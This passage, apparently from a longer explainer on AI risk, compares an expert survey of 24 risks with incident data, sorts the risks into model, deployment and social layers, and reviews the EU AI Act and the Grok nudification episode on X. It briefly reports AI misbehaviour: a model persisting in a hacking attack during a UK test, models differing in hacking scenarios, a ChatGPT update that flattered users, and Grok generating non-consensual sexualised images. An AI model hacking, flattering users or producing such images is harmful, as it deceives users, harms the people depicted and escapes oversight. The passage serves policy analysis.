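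Competition had the largest proportional fall in the table, from 16.6 to 7 per cent. If the "main" risks are those where intervention does the most good, this seems to favour the social layer. But the pragmatic scenario assumes that companies and governments make sensible efforts, and a race discourages much of that effort, so part of the fall results from the scenario's own assumption. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately kept the scenario vague, so experts may have imagined different measures.

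The panel may have been too pessimistic overall. Its members specialise in AI risk and many volunteered, so they may worry more about it than other experts do. They have no track record as forecasters, and earlier research found that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than the best forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues report that the estimates agree with those on forecasting platforms to within a factor of ten, but by that standard a panel estimate of 20 per cent would agree with a platform estimate of 2 per cent.

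MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports that the researchers warned against combining the 24 figures into a total, because the risks overlap and affect one another. Even with pragmatic measures, 24 risks of more than 5 per cent each would add up to over 120 per cent.

### Who is exposed and who should act

The experts rated AI users and the people affected by AI decisions as most vulnerable to the risks, with a median of 4 or 5 out of 5 for both groups on nearly every risk. They gave most of the responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose models and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, also with medians of 4 or 5. They mostly rated the public's responsibility at 2 or 3. Air travel has a similar split, since passengers depend on engineers and regulators to prevent crashes. But airlines and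 manufacturers face binding standards and lawsuits, and Saeri and colleagues think comparable pressure on AI companies is weak or missing.

A developer acts in all three layers, since it trains the weights, decides who gets the model and may lobby against regulation. This result therefore doesn't show that the panel saw the model as the source of risk. The survey's definition of responsibility also combined a duty to act, the ability to act and a part in causing the harm, so a regulator could get a 5 for its duty to protect people from a danger it did nothing to create.

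Some participants disagreed with the majority. One compared AI to a knife, arguing that if courts blamed manufacturers for stabbings, manufacturers would make only blunt knives, and a determined attacker would use a club. Another thought social media was a better comparison, since users share falsehoods there but the platform is the best place to intervene. The knife comparison works best for uses a developer cannot foresee or detect. It is less convincing for a company that hosts its model and can close an abusive account, which a knife maker cannot do.

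### Sorting the 24 risks into layers

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which layer each risk belongs to, so we sorted the risks below using the boundary rule we apply to all the cases here.

| Layer | Risks |
|---|---|
| Model (9) | Dangerous capabilities; misalignment; lack of capability or robustness; lack of transparency; false information; discrimination; unequal performance across groups; toxic content; loss of privacy |
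| Deployment (6) | Weapons and cyberattacks; disinformation and surveillance; fraud and scams; security weaknesses in AI systems; loss of human agency; risks from many agents interacting |
| Social and cultural systems (9) | Competitive dynamics; power centralisation; inequality and unemployment; governance failure; devaluation of human effort; loss of a shared reality; overreliance; environmental harm; AI welfare |

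With this sorting, one risk in each layer has the panel's top score of 3.49, so the top scores do not support any one of the three answers over the others.

Several placements are open to argument. Saeri and colleagues use "dangerous capabilities" for mass harm through misuse, misalignment or accident, and "weapons and cyberattacks" for people deliberately using AI to attack. They acknowledge that an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon could belong in either category. If the main concern is misuse, dangerous capabilities could move to deployment, because misuse depends on who has access. Weapons and cyberattacks could move to the model, because an attacker needs a model that can help. Weidinger and colleagues point out that the harm from false information depends partly on product design and on society, so that category could move too.

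The next table counts how many of the leading risks fall in each layer, in the order model, deployment, social.

| Sorting | Five most severe risks | Five risks above 10% with pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2, 1, 2 | 1, 1, 3 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks move to the model | 3, 0, 2 | 2, 0, 3 |
| Dangerous capabilities and false information move to deployment | 0, 3, 2 | 0, 2, 3 |
| False information moves to the social layer | 1, 1, 3 | 1, 1, 3 |

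Defensibly moving one or two risks to a different layer can put any layer first among the most severe risks. The social layer's lead in the last column is less sensitive to such changes but still fragile. If environmental harm counts as a deployment risk, because companies choose how much to run their models and what power sources to use, the first row becomes 1, 2, 2. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, the fewest for any risk.

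The survey's categories also influence the result. If it had listed cyberattacks, bioweapons and autonomous weapons separately, deployment might have had three leading risks instead of one, or none if each had scored lower. Some categories are also defined in a way that nearly determines their rating. The survey defined dangerous capabilities as ones that increase a system's "potential to cause mass harm", so it would be strange to rate them as mild.

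Competition is also hard to count because the harm it causes can be counted under other risks. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, Peter Slattery, one of the study's authors, calls competition "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". If a race leads a company to release a model that then helps someone attack a power grid, the same disaster could raise the scores for competition, weapons and dangerous capabilities.

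The ranking changed again when the researchers asked all the experts to pick their three greatest concerns from the full list. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, with 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation, with 23.5 per cent. Competition was not in the top five. Overreliance came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

### Coding risks by their causes

The 24 categories come from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which *The AI risk repository* (2026) describes as a living database of 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists and frameworks. It also classifies risks by cause, which sounds closer to the question of layers. The scheme, set out in the MIT AI Risk Repository's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, asks three things about each risk:

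- whether an AI system or a human causes it;
- whether the outcome is an expected or an unexpected result of pursuing a goal;
- whether it occurs before or after deployment.

A criminal who uses a chatbot for fraud is easy to classify as human, intentional and after deployment. But the code "human" also covers a careless customer, a company that removes a safeguard and a parliament that passes a bad law, so it cannot separate deployment risks from those of social systems. The code "after deployment" records when a risk occurs rather than where the fault began. For example, the flattering ChatGPT update affected users after its release, but the flattery came from training, and people decided to release the update.

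According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Updates* (2024), a risk that spans several causal factors, such as one that arises both before and after deployment, is coded as "Other". That is reasonable for a catalogue, but it makes the scheme least informative about harms that depend on several layers at once. A single author codes each update, which probably helps consistency but leaves nobody else to catch a doubtful judgement.

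A tally of these codes would show how often researchers have described a kind of cause, not how often that cause does harm. If ten frameworks mention biased hiring software, it adds ten to the tally, even if they all rely on the same case. The AI Incident Database also uses the MIT scheme to classify incidents, and there the codes at least describe events that people have reported, although the gaps in news coverage remain.

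### Looking back and looking ahead

Much of the conflict between Hoffmann and the panel arises because they measured different things. Hoffmann counted events, whatever their size, while the experts estimated how bad each risk could become. The experts did not rank unreliable AI, listed as "lack of capability or robustness", among the five most severe risks, but they could still agree with Hoffmann that AI failures cause the most incidents.

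People still disagree about how far the past is a guide to stronger systems. The lack of an AI catastrophe in the database's first five years is only weak evidence that the panel's estimates are too high. If the panel's 21.5 per cent risk from dangerous capabilities had applied to that five-year period, the chance of no such catastrophe would still have been 78.5 per cent. If the risk had been only 1 per cent, as a sceptic might believe, the chance would have been 99 per cent. Five years without a catastrophe are therefore only about 1.26 times as likely on the sceptic's view (0.99 ÷ 0.785), which should hardly change anyone's mind. They are even weaker evidence about models that did not exist at the time.

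The experts had no AI catastrophes to learn from either. Saeri and colleagues found that they disagreed most about the chance of the worst outcomes, and that the lack of past cases makes estimates for misalignment, dangerous capabilities and power centralisation especially hard to check. Incident records are probably the better guide to biased scores, fraud and careless automation, because these harms recur and people can study them. For harms without precedent, the reasons behind an estimate matter more than how many experts share it.

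The cyberattacks of autumn 2026 came after both studies and partly fit each. Better tools seem to explain the rise in attacks, which is consistent with the panel's concern about them, but ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks that Britain's cyber agency had seen.

Better data could narrow the disagreement. Hoffmann wants governments to require incident reports with details of the AI system involved. If the reports also recorded how many people used the system and who was supposed to supervise it, researchers could compare rates of harm between strong and weak models in similar settings. Saeri and colleagues suggest repeating their survey as AI improves. They could also ask for predictions they can check within a year, such as how many of the next 200 randomly chosen incidents will involve misuse. Experts who predicted badly would deserve less trust, though accurate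 predictions about such incidents wouldn't rule out being wrong about catastrophes.

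## How the EU's AI Act divides regulation between models and uses

Researchers can leave open which layer a risk belongs to, but legislators have to decide who must do what, and by when. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this with one set of rules for models, regardless of how they are used, and another for uses, regardless of the model involved.

### Rules for models

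General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can do many kinds of task. Article 53 requires developers that offer such a model in the EU to document it and have a copyright policy, with some exemptions for open models. If the model has "systemic risk", Article 55 also requires developers to test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it from attackers.

Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capability is hard to measure, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. GPAI Safeguards notes that the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models, can also designate other models.

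A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of weights by the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data, and then by six. For a model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24,

which is just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens, the same model would be over it.

The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) explains how developers can meet these duties. It lists three groups of possible sources of systemic risk. The first is capabilities, such as hacking and evading human oversight. The second is propensities, such as misalignment, discriminatory bias and "lawlessness", which means acting without reasonable regard for the law or other people's protected interests. The third is the conditions of use, such as access to tools, the level of human oversight, how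 the developer releases the model, the number of users and how vulnerable the surroundings are. The attack during the UK government test would fit all three groups, since it involved hacking skill, a propensity to persist and an open internet connection.

The Code therefore covers much more than capability. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities, so propensities and conditions of use matter only for models that have already passed a capability test. Developers must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

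### Rules for uses

Article 5 bans some practices. Article 6 classes others as high-risk, either because the AI is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because Annex III lists the use. According to the National Law Review, the listed areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

Annex III applies regardless of computing power. It also covers systems that help authorities grant or reclaim public benefits, so it would include the risk model in the Dutch childcare scandal, which used far fewer than 10^25 operations. The AI Act would have required the Dutch authorities to examine the model's data for bias and enable officials to oversee it properly, but it would not have changed the harsh benefits law.

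### One model in two products

Suppose a developer trains a model above the compute threshold. A software company builds two products on it, a writing aid and a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer buys both. The Act calls the software company the "provider" of these products and the employer their "deployer".

| Who | Duties for the writing aid | Duties for the ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
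| Model developer | Articles 53 and 55: document the model, test it, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | The same |
| Software company | Article 50: tell users when they are dealing with AI, and mark generated text so that machines can detect it | Articles 8 to 17 and 43: manage risks, check the data, keep records, design for human oversight, and assess the product before selling it |
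| Employer | Article 4: support staff in learning about AI | Article 26 as well: assign competent people to oversee the tool, monitor it, and tell applicants about it |

The developer's duties are the same in both columns because they depend on the model rather than how it is used. Nearly all the additional duties for hiring fall on the other two companies. If the model tends to mark down people who have taken time off to raise children, the fault is in the weights, but the software company has the more specific duty to look for it. That company may have no access to the weights and so be unable to correct them. Article 53 helps a little by requiring the developer to tell companies that build on its model what it can and can't do.

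The employer could also buy only the writing aid and tell it to rank applicants. Article 25 treats a company that changes a product's purpose in this way as the provider of a high-risk system, with all the provider's duties. The rule is sensible for deliberate changes, but it will be hard to enforce against a busy manager who pastes twenty CVs into a chatbot.

The Act imposes few duties for the writing aid because its harms are less visible. A notice that AI is involved is unlikely to protect a writer from a biased assistant, since even specific warnings failed to do so in the autocomplete experiments.

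### What Grok allowed on X

In late December 2025, users of the social network X could reply to someone's photograph and ask the chatbot Grok to undress the person in it, and Grok publicly posted the altered picture. Elon Musk's xAI owns X and makes Grok. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) notes that the image features were free at first, with daily limits.

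Tools for making such pictures already existed, but they took more effort to use, as Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026) explain in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. An abuser had to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the image in private and post it elsewhere, whereas on X a single public reply replaced these steps.

Interest rose sharply on 31 December, when Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. Over the next nine days Grok posted more than 4.4 million images, about 14 times as many as in the nine days before. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, conservatively estimate that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the number of sexualised images at just over 3 million, but it included images of men and children and counted pictures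 of people in underwear or swimwear as sexualised.

The group also found 101 sexualised images of children in a random sample of 20,000. The Independent gives the total for the period the group studied as 4.6 million images, so the estimate for children is

101 ÷ 20,000 × 4,600,000 ≈ 23,000.

### What happened after each restriction

Around 9 January, X limited Grok's image feature on the network to paying subscribers. Conger and colleagues report that this significantly reduced the number of images, but give no figure. *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief from the European non-profit AI Forensics, reports that verified users made 22 per cent of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. As a rough estimate, the total would have fallen by nearly four fifths if those users continued at the same rate and few other people subscribed. AI Forensics objects that X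 was charging for the capability instead of removing it.

On 14 January X announced that it had blocked the Grok account from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing. DW reported that the block also applied to subscribers. AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images showing people in minimal attire had fallen from about half at the end of December to below 10 per cent by 13 or 14 January. Because the drop came before the announcement or at about the same time, X may have introduced some safeguards without announcing them. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

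Neither restriction covered Grok's separate app and website. On 20 January AI Forensics reported that people could still use Grok to make sexualised images of individuals, and that most of the 2,000 conversations it analysed contained nudity or sexual activity.

The abuse on X also continued. Fontana and colleagues examined about 50,000 public conversations from 19 February to 27 March in which Grok had made an image. In 1,526 of them (3.05 per cent), Grok supplied intimate imagery of a real person at a user's request. In 57 of these, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, so those requests may have been consensual. The 3 per cent can't be compared with the January figures, because the researchers counted conversations and used a different definition.

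The episode is fairly convincing evidence that deployment affects harm. Grok could still make these pictures in the app after X had made them much harder to get on the network, so the drop on X came mainly from changes in access and safeguards. Fading interest or fear of prosecution may also have contributed. The surge had a social cause, since the feature was already in use when Musk's post drew attention to it. The changes on X were only a partial fix, because people who wanted such pictures could go to another product from the same company.

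Fontana and colleagues also provide some evidence for a simpler remedy. Nine users accounted for 20.3 per cent of the confirmed cases. Closing their accounts would have required no change to the model, and is the kind of defence outside the model that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. Some of those users would have opened new accounts, however.

### From outrage to a ban

The rules already in force had not prevented this. xAI had signed the Code's safety chapter, which names child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images as examples of risks to consider. But the Code is voluntary, and the Commission began enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose models only in August 2026. X also has duties under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, and the Commission opened an investigation in January. AI Forensics points out that the law covered X but not Grok's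 own app and website.

Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. The EU chose to add a ban on "nudifier" systems, which the European Parliament proposed in March and agreed on with the member states in May. Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI 'nudifier' apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026) links the ban to the global anger over Grok. The ban became part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July. The ban itself has applied since 2 December 2026.

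The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), places the risk in products and their use. It explains that the ban "should not prevent providers from developing the technical capabilities" to generate or alter images. A provider breaks the rule in either of two cases:

- It sells a system intended to make intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.
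- Its system foreseeably and repeatably produces such material, and it has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent this.

A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for this purpose, so generating an image by accident is not a violation. A provider can choose any combination of measures that works. Some measures, such as cleaning the training data and teaching the model to refuse, change the model, while others, such as filters and limits on use, apply at deployment.

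The second case matters most for products like Grok, which have many other uses. It also worried people who release open models. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German organisation that studies automated decisions, argued in April that providers who take proper precautions should not be liable when someone else jailbreaks their system. The final text partly meets this concern, because it requires only reasonable measures and takes open release into account.

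The ban was a response to anger over a wider range of images than it covers. It applies to realistic images that expose intimate parts or show sexual activity, but not to partial nudity. A picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini, made without her consent, would usually be legal under this rule, as would many of the millions of images that Grok posted in January. AI Forensics had warned that definitions based on explicit content miss much of the harm, giving the example of an image altered to remove a Muslim woman's hijab.

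Enforcement has hardly begun. The day after the ban took effect, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. One day is too short to judge a law, but Fontana and colleagues cite a study which found that a new American law had not reduced activity on three forums for such images. A ban will probably work better against a large company like X, which has much to lose, than against an anonymous website. The Omnibus also gives the Commission power to supervise AI systems built into very large platforms, which should make it easier to apply both laws to Grok on X.

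### The postponed duties

The same amendment postponed most of the Act's rules for high-risk uses. The duties for uses listed in Annex III, including the ranking tool in the example, were due on 2 August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products will follow on 2 August 2028. The AI Office has been enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, including the developer's duty to assess a model's systemic risks, since August 2026. For the 16 months from then until December 2027, an employer has no duty under the Act to supervise the tool that rejects applicants.

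The EU's main reason for the delay is that the technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, as were the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the rules. Without standards, each company would have to guess what counts as adequate human oversight, and a small one might spend a lot of money on the wrong measures. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* adds that fixed dates give companies certainty, and the Commission presented the package as a way to make Europe more competitive.

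The case against the delay is that its harms fall on other people. If one ranking tool screens 100,000 applicants a month, it will screen 1.6 million in the 16 months before the duties apply. Discrimination and data protection laws still protect them, but a rejected applicant will struggle to use those laws if she never learns that software ranked her. The amendment's claim that it does not reduce the level of protection is hard to accept for this period.

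High-risk systems already on the market when the AI Act's duties begin can generally stay there without meeting them, as long as their design does not change significantly. A company that starts selling a ranking tool to private employers in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it for years without meeting the duties. It would also have a reason not to improve the tool much, since a significant change would bring it under the full rules. Although the lack of standards is a good reason to postpone the duties, it is a weak reason to exempt products launched during the delay.

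### Where each approach falls short

The great advantage of compute is that a developer knows roughly how much it will use before the model exists. But compute is a poor measure of capability, and it gets worse with time. If a certain level of ability takes 4 × 10^25 operations to reach today, and better methods halve that figure every year, then in three years a model with the same ability will need only 5 × 10^24 and will fall below the threshold. Some improvements, such as the GPT-4o revision in the persuasion experiments, barely change the amount of compute used.

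The threshold also doesn't measure propensity, or how a model tends to behave. Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 behaved very differently in the same hacking scenarios, and no one could have predicted from compute figures which was safer. The AI Office can correct some of these errors by designating models individually, and the Code calls for developers to examine propensities. Neither remedy helps with simple systems, which matter because past harm has had little to do with how capable the AI was.

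Lists of uses cover simple systems but miss uses that legislators did not foresee. The original Article 5 did not mention nudification, and the ban took effect eleven months after the practice surged on X. That was fast for the EU, and it took a worldwide scandal. General-purpose chatbots are harder to regulate by use because their users decide what they are for. Someone may ask the same assistant for a recipe and then for advice on leaving her husband, and neither request makes it a high-risk system. The April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users would not obviously have fallen under any listed use.

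Neither approach does much to address slow effects on culture and the distribution of power. The Code names concentration of power and harm to democratic processes among the risks that developers should consider. But each developer assesses only the risks from its own model, and could truthfully report that its contribution was small, even if people were losing their influence through thousands of separate decisions by companies using many different models. The Code's category of harmful manipulation concerns "strategic distortion", so it does not cover a writing aid that makes everyone sound alike as a side effect. Taxes, competition law and labour law could do more about such effects, though none of them was written for that purpose.
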